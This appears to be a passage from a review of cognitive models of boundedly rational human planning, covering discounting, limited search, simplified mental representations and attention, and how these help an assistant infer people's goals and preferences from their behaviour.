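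None of these simulated people is a full process model of human thinking. Even the short-sighted ones consider every option within their horizon and calculate its value without error. They never run out of time or fail to notice a shop. The studies are good evidence that an AI needs more than a model of noisy rationality, but much of what they add is a more accurate description of the problem the person is solving.

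Hyperbolic discounting shows why the level can matter even when the choices are the same, because researchers have derived the same curve in more than one way. One derivation, which *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes as widely adopted, starts from risk. Suppose a reward may disappear before it arrives, at a constant rate λ that the person does not know. If the plausible values of λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward survives until time t is

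E[ e^(−λt) ] = 1/(1 + kt).

Discounting is then a rational response to an uncertain world, and a computational-level description is enough.

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, obtain the curve from people who are perfectly patient but bad at imagining the future. When such a person imagines a reward t steps away, they get its true value plus random noise with variance σ²t, since distant events are harder to imagine. They combine this impression with what they know about such rewards in general, which have an average value of 0 and a variance of v. By Bayes' rule, their best estimate is

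imagined value × v/(v + σ²t) = imagined value × 1/(1 + αt), with α = σ²/v.

The noise averages to zero, so on average the person acts as if they discounted hyperbolically. With α = 1, they treat a reward three steps away as worth a quarter of its true value, although they care about it fully.

This explanation refers to a mental process and, unlike a fixed taste for early rewards, predicts that people will discount less when they have more experience of a choice or more time to think about it. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a similar task about foraging. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) extends the idea, arguing that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones because higher stakes justify more mental effort, which makes the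 imagined future less noisy. The paper supports this with two earlier data sets and a new experiment.

Fitting k to Alice's walks could give the same number under each explanation, but an assistant should not treat the explanations alike. If Alice fears that the café will be full, the assistant could book a table. If she imagines distant lunches poorly, it could remind her how much she enjoyed the last one. On Gabaix and Laibson's account, she would see no reason to have the donut shop hidden from her map, because she has no problem with self-control. If she does have a self-control problem, the reminder may do little good, since she already knew at the start that she preferred the café. The assistant would help her more by suggesting Beth's route.

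## Simulated people with limited planning and attention

The models above change one part of an ideal planner, but simulating an Alice who ran out of time to plan, or failed to notice a shop, would require a different kind of model. A researcher can simulate how a person searches for a plan, when they stop searching, and which parts of the situation they take into account.

### Planning a little at a time

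In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a simulated person who plans part of the way to a goal, acts on that plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. They call their method for inferring this person's goal Sequential Inverse Plan Search.

The simulated person looks for a route with a version of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each position s that the person might explore next, A* adds the length of the route so far, c(s), to a rough estimate of the distance left, h(s). Ordinary A* always explores the position with the lowest total. The simulated person chooses at random, with

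P(explore s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / γ).

In most of the tests γ = 0.1, so if each step has length 1, the person is about 22,000 times less likely to explore a position whose total is one step longer. Their mistakes therefore come mainly from the rough estimate and from stopping early. In the grid worlds, the estimate counts the squares to the goal as if there were no walls or doors. Before each search, the person also draws a random limit on how many positions to explore, 38 on average. The researchers chose this setting themselves, whereas other work fits planning budgets to records of human decisions. When the search reaches its limit, the person walks to the last position they explored and searches again from there.

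In Chan and colleagues' short-horizon simulations, rewards beyond the horizon have no effect, whereas here the rough estimate leads the person towards a distant goal before they have worked out how to get there.

The observer is a particle filter, like the one in the model of how people sort objects into groups. Each of its hypotheses consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

1. Draw goals at random, about ten hypotheses for each possible goal. Give them equal weights and no plans yet.
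2. When the person acts, look up what each hypothesis predicts they would do now. If its plan has run out, run the simulated planner to extend it.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis.
4. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, drop unlikely ones and copy likely ones.
5. For difficult cases, revise some hypotheses. Try a goal near the person's current position, or return to about the moment when a plan stopped matching and plan again from there.

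The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by its hypotheses. In the third step, the observer allows for errors of about a quarter of a square in the person's position, so a hypothesis that places the person one square off keeps only about 1/3,000 as much weight as one that places them correctly. The simulated person makes errors while planning but then follows the plan exactly, so a few moves can be strong evidence about the goal.

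### A goal the person never reaches

In one test world, a person walks through a maze to fetch a red, yellow or blue gem. Locked doors block the way, and each key works only once. The person picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze, and opens the first door to the blue gem. They now have no key for the next door and cannot reach any gem.

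Sequential Inverse Plan Search does not favor any gem when the person takes the key. It rules out the red gem when they pass its door, then infers that they want the blue gem, and this inference does not change after they get stuck. It can do this because someone who stops planning early and uses the rough estimate, which ignores doors, could easily waste a key to get closer to the gem.

An observer that assumed noisy rationality still rated the red gem most likely after the person used the key. Because it discounted distant rewards, it favoured gems the person could reach sooner. Once no route led to any gem, all actions had equal value under every goal, so further actions did not change its estimates of the person's goal.

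The two observers also differed when a person turned back for a second key. Under noisy rationality, turning back may be a random slip, so that observer updated its guess slowly. The limited-planning observer switched its guess to the blue gem almost at once. In a pilot study of ten paths, its answers correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for noisy rationality. The paper reports eight volunteers in one place and five in another, so this is weak evidence about how people read each other.

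### Accuracy and running time

The larger tests used four worlds: a taxi picking up a passenger, the gem mazes, lettered blocks that a person stacks to spell a word, and attacks on computer servers. For each observer, the table shows how often its top guess was correct three quarters of the way through an imperfect path, followed by its average computing time per step.

| World | Possible goals | Limited planning | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with advance knowledge | Shortest plans |
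|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 79%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Gems | 3 | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Blocks | 5 | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Servers | 20 | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

Noisy rationality did no better than chance for the gems and servers, because those worlds have too many situations for the program to work out the best action in each. The version with advance knowledge concentrated on situations the researchers already knew would occur on the test paths, which a real assistant could not do.

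The observer in the last column is the biggest challenge to the process model, because it had the best or equal best accuracy in every world without modelling how anyone plans. After each step, it calculated the shortest remaining route to every goal and assigned each goal a probability that fell exponentially with the number of steps the person had wasted on the way to it. But it took three to twelve times as long as Sequential Inverse Plan Search, and it could not explain a failed plan. In the maze where the person wasted a key, it ended up treating all three gems as equally likely. Most of the test worlds do not allow irreversible mistakes, so the averages hardly measure this weakness.

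Sequential Inverse Plan Search also had an advantage in these tests, since the imperfect paths came from the same simulated planner it assumed, with the same settings. To check whether its performance depended on this advantage, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had five people produce 30 paths each. The method's top guess was right for 79% of their gem paths and 73% of their block towers, again three quarters of the way through.

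The observer does need a reasonable idea of how people estimate their distance from a goal. With the lettered blocks, when simulated people used a good estimate, the observer identified their goals 77% of the time if it assumed the same estimate. Accuracy fell to 33% if it assumed a crude estimate, which only counted the goal's unmet requirements. When simulated people used the crude estimate, accuracy was 37% if the observer assumed that estimate and 43% if it assumed the good one. Their behaviour was so erratic that knowing how they planned did not help.

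### A simplified picture of the task

The simulated person in the gem maze knows about every wall and door, and only the search is limited. Real people also leave things out of their mental picture of a problem. Someone planning a walk across town thinks about a closed bridge and ignores most of the parked cars. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified picture a construal. Under their theory of value-guided construal, they propose that people choose a construal that balances usefulness against complexity.

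The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the world contained only what is in c. U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, and C(c) is the number of things in c. VOR stands for "value of representation".

Suppose a walk takes 20 minutes, and the usual route has roadworks and a puddle. Running into the roadworks unprepared adds 8 minutes, while planning a way round them adds 3. Stepping in the puddle is as bad as losing half a minute, and avoiding it takes no extra time. The effort of keeping one thing in mind is as bad as losing 1 minute.

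| Construal | Result of the plan | Things in mind | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −28.5 | 0 | −28.5 |
| Roadworks | −23.5 | 1 | −24.5 |
| Puddle | −28 | 1 | −29 |
| Both | −23 | 2 | −25 |

The best construal contains the roadworks but not the puddle, so the person plans a detour around the roadworks, then steps in the puddle and gets wet feet. They dislike wet feet, but not enough to keep the puddle in mind. An observer who assumed they had considered everything would wrongly conclude that they don't care about getting wet feet.

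The theory is still largely a computational-level description, even though it concerns attention. To make predictions, Ho and colleagues have a computer plan with every possible construal and compare the results. They say this procedure is not a process model of how people find a good construal.

### What people notice in a maze

To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had people move a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze had seven obstacles and a fixed cross of walls. After each maze, the experimenters highlighted one obstacle at a time and asked how aware of it the participant had been. The 161 people in the analysis reported more awareness of the obstacles that value-guided construal predicted they would include in their mental picture of the maze.

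People might simply remember the obstacles they passed, so the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered to the plan. They hid all the obstacles as soon as a participant moved, then showed the participant two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted how accurate participants were and how confident they felt.

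Ho and colleagues also ran two control groups. One group looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but only to watch for a red dot. The other followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. The theory still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for both groups' answers, so neither looking at the patterns nor following a route fully explains the result. In another version, 346 people could see an obstacle only while the mouse was over it, and the theory predicted which obstacles they uncovered and for how long.

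The researchers compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including distance from the start and how often a search algorithm ran into the obstacle. They removed each predictor in turn from a combined statistical model. Removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or second most for every measure. In the ordinary mazes, distance from the route predicted awareness better than value-guided construal did, which shows why the specially designed mazes were necessary.

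Later work has found gaps in the theory. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025) expected attention to spill over from relevant obstacles to their neighbours. Their three maze experiments showed that spatial properties of visual attention affect how people plan, which a formula that only counts the things in a construal cannot represent.

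*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process model to replace the theory. In this Just-in-Time model, a person starts with an almost empty mental picture and imagines moving towards the goal. When the imagined route runs into an object, the person adds the object to the picture and replans. Objects they have not needed for a while tend to drop out of memory. In Ho and colleagues' two mouse experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with what people uncovered, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two models predicted people's memory of the obstacles about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

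To separate the models, Chen and colleagues asked people to predict which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing through some obstacles. The ball would hit some obstacles without this changing the bucket, and would hit others only about half the time but with a large effect on where it landed. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the obstacles that affect the answer, and the Just-in-Time model predicts better memory for the ones the ball hits. People better remembered the ones the ball hits, and their memory correlated at 0.84 with the Just-in-Time model's predictions and −0.65 with those of value-guided construal. Value-guided construal was wrong about which details people keep in mind in this task, though predicting where a ball falls is different from choosing a route.

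The choice between these models affects what an observer can conclude about preferences. If people notice whatever is worth noticing, a shopper who passes over a much cheaper packet of peanuts has probably considered it and prefers the one they chose. If people notice only what lies along the first plan that comes to mind, the shopper may never have noticed the cheaper packet.

### Inferring what a driver ignores

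*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* predicts what someone will notice, given the task. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Sounak Banerjee and colleagues reverse the inference and estimate what a person tends to ignore from what they do. They add habits of attention to value-guided construal. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, and a driver from southern California to disregard it. The probability of a construal C becomes

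P(C) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + …),

where n₁ is the number of objects of one kind in C, such as ice patches, and λ₁ is the driver's bias towards noticing them. With λ = −10 for ice, the driver will usually overlook a patch unless doing so would lose them more than 11 points, which is 10 for the bias and 1 for the effort of keeping the patch in mind. The observer looks for the values of λ that make the driver's actions most probable, averaging over the construals the driver might have had.

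In the simplest tests, a car moves up a grid. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. On ice, the car slides sideways with probability 0.4. In one scene, a driver with λ = −10 for ice crosses the first ice patch but avoids the second. A driver with λ = −100 crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. From 125 trips per driver, across 25 scenes, their program recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but not those for parked cars. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and also misses out on the 100 points for arriving, so a driver with a bias of −50 still notices one in the way, as a driver with a bias of 50 does, and the two can't be told apart by their trips. The bias could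 still affect their driving where less is at stake, such as in a slow-moving car park.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who overlooks ice. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with λ = −10 for ice and gave the program the true rewards. The program could add a reward for driving on ice, including a separate one for ice between cones, and could adjust how random and how short-sighted the driver was. The original driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often. The best-fitting driver crossed mostly the first patch, behaved more randomly, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

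Adding a reward for ice makes the modeled driver seek out ice while still accounting for the danger of sliding. The real driver did not want to be on ice and did not expect to slide. An assistant that misread the mistake as a preference might choose an icy road when the driver needed a warning.

The researchers picked this single scene to show that the failure can happen. They also allowed only a few kinds of added reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a much less restricted reward function could have fitted the driver's behaviour more closely.

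### Twelve minutes of driving

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten traffic scenes from recordings published by Waymo, the self-driving car company. In each scene, the simulated driver of one car was a neural network that had already learned to drive in a simulator, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. To imitate limited attention, the researchers hid vehicles from the simulated driver. On one motorway, it passed safely when it could see only the car it needed to overtake. When it could see only a car behind it, it drove straight towards its destination and crashed.

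In one study, 215 simulated drivers had different biases about which vehicles they noticed. The biases depended on where another vehicle was relative to the driver's direction of travel, which way it was heading, and whether it was getting closer. A program reliably recovered all three biases from 12 minutes of driving per driver, split into 80 trips of 9 seconds each. In a separate test using 1.5 to 75 minutes of data, the errors levelled off at about 12 minutes.

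The scenes were real, but the drivers were simulated. As in the earlier simulations, their behaviour came from the same model that the program used to interpret it. Each driver could see only one other vehicle, which stayed the same for the whole trip. Real drivers check their mirrors and look again when something moves. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people change their picture of a task while they plan, even in a maze where nothing moves.

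The program also knew what the drivers wanted, which an assistant usually has to find out. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) jointly infer what a person wants and how that person understands the task. In their example, someone prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but has not noticed that people can walk through some of the buildings. In one of three towns, streets lead to the bakery, and the person goes there. In the other two, the only route is through an unlocked building, so the person settles for fast food.

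An observer that assumes the person knows every route confidently concludes that they prefer fast food. The joint observer considers each combination of preference and awareness. Someone who knew about the unlocked buildings would have gone to their favourite place every time, and an unaware person who preferred fast food would never have gone to the bakery. Only an unaware person who prefers the bakery fits all three trips. Of 100 volunteers who saw the same paths on a grid, 70 also identified the right preference. If the observer had seen only the two trips to the fast-food restaurant, a preference for fast food would have explained them just as well.

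Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward an AI can lose by ignoring the person's simplified picture:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D.

R_max is the largest reward for a single step, γ is the discount factor, and D measures the largest difference between what the person expects an action to do and what it really does. Someone who thinks an open door is a wall has D = 2, the highest possible value. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the formula then allows a loss of up to 180, although two plans in such a world can differ in value by at most 20. The bakery example is therefore a better guide than the formula to how much harm this mistake can do.

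### When a limited planner takes less computing

Sequential Inverse Plan Search models a person in more detail than a method that assumes near-optimal behaviour, but it often needs less computing because it plans only as far ahead as the simulated person does. The near-optimal method has to work out the best action in every situation, for every goal, before the person moves. In the gem mazes, which have about 100,000 situations, this took around 55 minutes and still did not produce usable answers, while the limited planner was ready in about three seconds. The programs ran on different computers, but the limited planner also examined far fewer situations, about 2,100 compared with 250,000. In the taxi world, which has only 125 situations, the near-optimal method was faster.

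A limited planner does not remove the problem of having many possible goals. The computing needed to simulate every goal grows in proportion to

number of goals × planning budget × number of steps.

A handful of lettered blocks can spell as many as 800 English words. If the observer checks every word against ten actions, with a budget of 100 search steps for each action, it might need 800,000 steps. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number by generating possible goals from the blocks already stacked. When someone has stacked "ink", the program adds "pink" as a possible goal. If the person then puts a T on top of the P, the program drops "pink", because someone who needed the P would not have buried it. This method was about as accurate as checking every word and took a fraction of the computing.

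Value-guided construal has the opposite difficulty. Knowing exactly how useful a simplified picture is requires comparing its plan with the full situation. Chen and colleagues point out that searching for the best simplification can therefore take more work than planning with everything included. Ho and colleagues' mazes have seven obstacles, so a computer has to consider 128 construals, and each extra obstacle doubles that number.

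The driving study avoided this by letting each driver see just one other vehicle. Even so, simulating 166 construals across the ten scenes took an hour. Inferring one driver's biases then took three and a half minutes on a laptop. A single scene with 15 other vehicles has 32,768 possible construals, and simulating them all at the same speed would take about eight days.

The Just-in-Time model needs no such search, since it adds an object only when an imagined route meets it. In 40 random mazes, Chen and colleagues compared it with planning from a full picture, a random picture and the best simplified picture, under many assumptions about how much effort memory and computation take. The Just-in-Time model usually gave the best overall balance. Planning from the full picture was better when computation took a lot of effort and memory took little, and value-guided construal was better when computation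 took none and memory took little. An observer could use the same procedure to simulate what a person notices, but Chen and colleagues tested it only as a model of attention and memory, not as a way to infer what people want.

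## Predicting recorded human decisions

Researchers can simulate what would follow if people planned in a particular way, but they need records of real decisions to test whether people do plan that way. To compare models on these records, they fit each model to some of the decisions and check how well it predicts the rest. Ho and Griffiths want models to be both accurate and general, but think researchers have tended to improve one quality at the expense of the other.

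### Choosing between gambles

Researchers have compared models most thoroughly on choices between two gambles, such as a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4. People's goals are unusually clear in these studies because the payoffs are real money. People may still differ in how much they dislike a loss, but the main unknown is how they turn payoffs and probabilities into a choice. The studies therefore test models of the planner more than methods for inferring rewards.

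In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, entrants received 90 pairs of gambles and the proportion of people who had chosen each gamble, and had to predict the proportions for new pairs. The published records, *Raw data for CPC2015* (2017), contain over 330,000 choices. Models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. The most accurate was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Erev, Ert and colleagues describe in *From anomalies to forecasts* (2017). They wanted to account for contradictory findings, such as people giving rare events too much weight in one-off choices but too little when relying on past experience.

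*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) sets out the model in detail. A simulated person values each gamble by adding up three things: an estimate of its expected value, the average of between one and three imagined outcomes, and random noise. The imagined outcomes come from one of four "sampling tools":

- One draws outcomes with their true probabilities.
- One treats all outcomes as equally likely.
- One considers only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.
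- One looks at the worst outcome.

The 80% chance of $4 has the higher expected value, $3.20, but it is worth only $2 if its two outcomes are treated as equally likely. It is also less likely than the certain $3 to bring a gain, and its worst outcome is nothing. Three of the four tools therefore favour the $3, which helps to explain why somemight turn down the better gamble. The standard version of BEAST predicts the proportion of a population that will turn it down, not a particular person's choice.

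Ho and Griffiths attribute BEAST's success to the small dataset, since 90 problems were too few for machine learning. With so little data, a model does best if its designers have already built in the right assumptions. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence for process models, such as BEAST, than it seems.

A second competition, in 2018, provided 210 problems for training. Accounts of its outcome differ. Ho and Griffiths write that fairly generic machine learning beat the psychological theories. The competition's own paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), reports that all but one of the submitted models made some use of behavioural theory. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) counts both competitions as wins for BEAST, and adds that hybrids of BEAST and machine learning have since achieved the best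 results on the largest data sets. The accounts differ partly because a machine-learning program that takes BEAST's predictions as an input can be counted as a success for either machine learning or behavioural theory.

### Nearly ten thousand problems

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues tested whether theory still helps when data are plentiful. They analysed choices on 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. An earlier paper on the same project, *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), reported a total of 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems.

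The researchers trained neural networks under different constraints, each of which expressed a psychological theory. Under expected utility theory, the probability of choosing gamble A is

P(A) ∝ exp(η × Σ u(xᵢ) pᵢ),

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ is its probability, u is how much people value each payoff, and η is how consistently they choose. This is noisy rationality, with η in place of β. Because the network can learn any smooth function u, its score is a good estimate of the best that noisy rationality can do on this task.

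Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, also allows for people distorting the probabilities. An unconstrained network can use any information about either gamble. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

| Model | What it can learn | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (noisy rationality) | The value of each payoff | 81.41% |
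| Prospect theory | Also how people distort probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of classic theories | Also which versions to apply to which problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything about the two gambles | 84.81% |

Noisy rationality came within 3.4 percentage points of the best model, but this score is the same whether the majority was 51% or 99%. Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on the squared error in the predicted proportions. By that measure, the largest improvement came from letting the value people give a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Noisy rationality cannot represent this dependence, because it values each option separately before comparing them. BEAST can represent some of it. BEAST did best with small amounts of data but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data increased.

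The unconstrained network offers little psychological insight, so the researchers looked at where simpler theories failed and built the mixture. It contains two functions for valuing payoffs, one of which gives losses extra weight. It also contains two ways of treating probabilities, one that uses them as stated and one that exaggerates small ones. Two other networks take both gambles as input and set how much weight each of these components gets. The mixture predicted choices in new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data.

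Needing less data matters for an assistant, which may have plenty of information about people in general but few records of its own user's decisions. Peterson and colleagues tested a similar case by adjusting the mixture, already trained on everyone's choices, to fit one participant at a time. The adjusted mixture's mean squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory.

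Despite its accuracy, the mixture doesn't settle how an assistant should choose on someone's behalf. It predicts when people will act as if losses matter more than gains, but it doesn't show whether the extra weight reflects what they care about or a mistake. An assistant picking a pension fund would have to decide which of the two value functions to use. The answer is obvious only when every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other. The mixture gives people a fixed probability of picking the worse gamble, and anyone would call that choice a mistake. That judgment rests on the normative assumption that people want more money, which the network didn't learn.

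Strategic decisions show the same pattern as gambles. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A deep neural network predicted these decisions better than the leading theories did.

### Inferring the goal and the amount of thought together

Choosing between two gambles takes little planning. For tasks that take more, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both a person's goal and how much computation the person did. Sequential Inverse Plan Search also simulates people who stop planning early, but its designers set the planning limits by hand.

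They illustrate the idea with someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. This person goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even though the orange star is no farther away. Noisy rationality predicts the same behaviour in both mazes, because the values of the options haven't changed. A limit on the person's search explains the difference, and an assistant that knew about this limit could help by pointing out the first turn.

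In the latent inference budget model, the probability of an action is

P(action | situation) = Σ_b P(b) × P(action | situation, R, b).

Here R is the reward function and b is the budget, the number of steps of computation before the person acts. "Latent" means the observer never sees b. The observer looks for the R and the probabilities of different budgets that together make the recorded actions most likely. Many planning methods improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. With these methods, the observer needs only one simulation, run with the largest budget, because it produces the results for all the smaller budgets along the way.

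Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | What the budget counts | Budget model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated routes through a maze | Steps of looking ahead | 44 | 20 |
| Human descriptions of colours, grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| The same descriptions, grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 82.7 | 83.5 |
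| Human chess moves, grouped by player's rating | Size of the search | 44.17 | 43.77 |

The large advantage in the first row comes from simulated people who actually planned with a fixed budget. The model recovered their budgets almost perfectly, while noisy rationality gave all five much the same β. Jacob and colleagues infer that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from the rewards, so even with the right kind of planner, the rewards were harder to recover than the budgets.

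In the colour task, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. The observer had to infer the intended colour from the words. Taking every description literally already gave 83.3% accuracy, which left little room for the budget to improve it.

The chess result is weaker evidence against noisy rationality than the table suggests, because the comparison model also searches ahead. It differs in that it fits how far the search strays from the moves people usually play. A model that imitated human moves without any search scored 42.06%. The researchers also assumed that everyone wanted to win, rather than inferring a goal from the chess data. They learned the value of positions from a large collection of games, then estimated the budgets.

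The budgets seem to measure something real. They were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents, and for games with more time per move. The model also treated the least successful pairs in the colour task as purely literal speakers. The observer of the airport driver lacked such a number, and so mistook extra time to think for a stronger preference. The chess games can't show whether the budget would prevent that mistake, because all the players had the same goal.

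### Looking ahead on the road

How far ahead someone thinks can also change from one moment to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The program learns one reward function and several policies for maximizing it. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate of the rewards after that. On the highway, these spans range from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A separate network learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

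The researchers kept some road layouts and traffic scenarios out of training and used them to test how often each method predicted a person's next action.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed amount of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
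| Direct copying of behaviour | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limited foresight clearly improves on the standard method, which assumes noisy rationality, and varying the foresight helps further. But the best predictor in the table has no reward function or planner. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as copying, at 79.4%, but it reached only 48.5% at the crossing. This is a small example of the trade-off between accuracy and generality.

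Copying lost its advantage when each program controlled the pedestrian or car from start to finish. At the crossing, the success rate of the program with varying foresight differed from each person's by 17.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.0 for copying. On the highway, the figures were 11.9 and 14.1.

The new method predicted decisions better than the standard one but inferred similar rewards. The correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75 at the crossing and 0.86 on the highway, not much lower than the correlation between two training runs of the same method. This agreement doesn't show whether the standard method was roughly right about what people wanted and wrong only about how they planned, or whether both methods share the same errors.

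The reward function is at least more than a copy of behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues divided the crossing data into ten kinds of situation, according to where the person was and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although people waited more often than they stepped forward in six. We would expect this if people wanted to get across and were waiting for a gap. The copying program cannot represent this difference between what people want and what they most often do.

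The inferred foresight is harder to interpret. On the highway, the change in a person's foresight near another car correlated at 0.42 with a questionnaire measure of acting without thinking, after the researchers controlled for task score. At the crossing, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The highway measure also varied a lot between training runs. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest putting people under time pressure to see whether the inferred foresight shrinks, which would be a much more direct test.

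Limited foresight has also worked on a far larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Kim, Jeong and colleagues note that, in this project, looking ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as unlimited foresight.

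### Preferences and beliefs together

Someone may choose a slow road because they like the view or because they wrongly believe it is fast. To tell these apart, an observer has to infer preferences and beliefs together, and a record of behaviour contains too little information for that. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with ten situations and two actions, in which the policy consists of 10 numbers, one probability for each situation, while the person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to consist of 211 numbers.

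Analysts therefore assume one part to infer another. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their rewards. Anderson and colleagues did the reverse in a study of professional tennis. They assumed that a server wants to win the game, and inferred what the server believes about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. The methods used for Alice's lunches and the unlocked buildings could infer both preferences and beliefs because they allowed only a few possibilities for each.

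The survey also describes a reward function that predicts perfectly but is wrong. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the fraction of the time the person takes it. Suppose a commuter catches the number 12 bus on 90% of mornings, because it connects with a train, and walks on the rest. The bus then gets a reward of log 0.9, about −0.11, and walking gets log 0.1, about −2.30. With β = 1, noisy rationality reproduces the 90% exactly.

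This reward function treats riding the bus as good in itself. If the timetable changes and the bus no longer meets the train, the function predicts that the commuter will keep catching the bus. A function that rewarded getting to work would predict a change in behavior. So observing the commuter in a new situation can reveal an error that observing more ordinary mornings would not. The survey cites a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. That proof assumes the planner is known, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when it isn't.

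### Language models as predictors of people

A neural network trained on gambles cannot predict how someone will cross a road. Centaur (2025) is a language model intended to overcome this limitation. Its developers further trained a version of Meta's Llama model on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur outperformed every specialised model built for a single task.

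Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind because it proposes no mechanisms. A serious theory of memory would rule out, for example, memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict people with such memories just as readily, if they existed and somebody trained it on their data. We therefore learn little from its predictive success about how real people remember or decide. Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur reads a description of each experiment, while the human participants often saw pictures and had to respond within a time limit. Nobody had given people the text-only versions for comparison.

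*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) provides further evidence against treating Centaur as a model of human thought. On one decision task, Llama Maverick, a general language model, predicted people almost as well as Centaur. The probabilities that the two models gave to people's actual choices differed by only about 3% on average, which was not statistically significant. Every other language model in the comparison also predicted people better than both the older Llama on which Centaur was based and a purpose-built cognitive model. If models with different training all predict people well, good prediction cannot show that any of them decides as people do.

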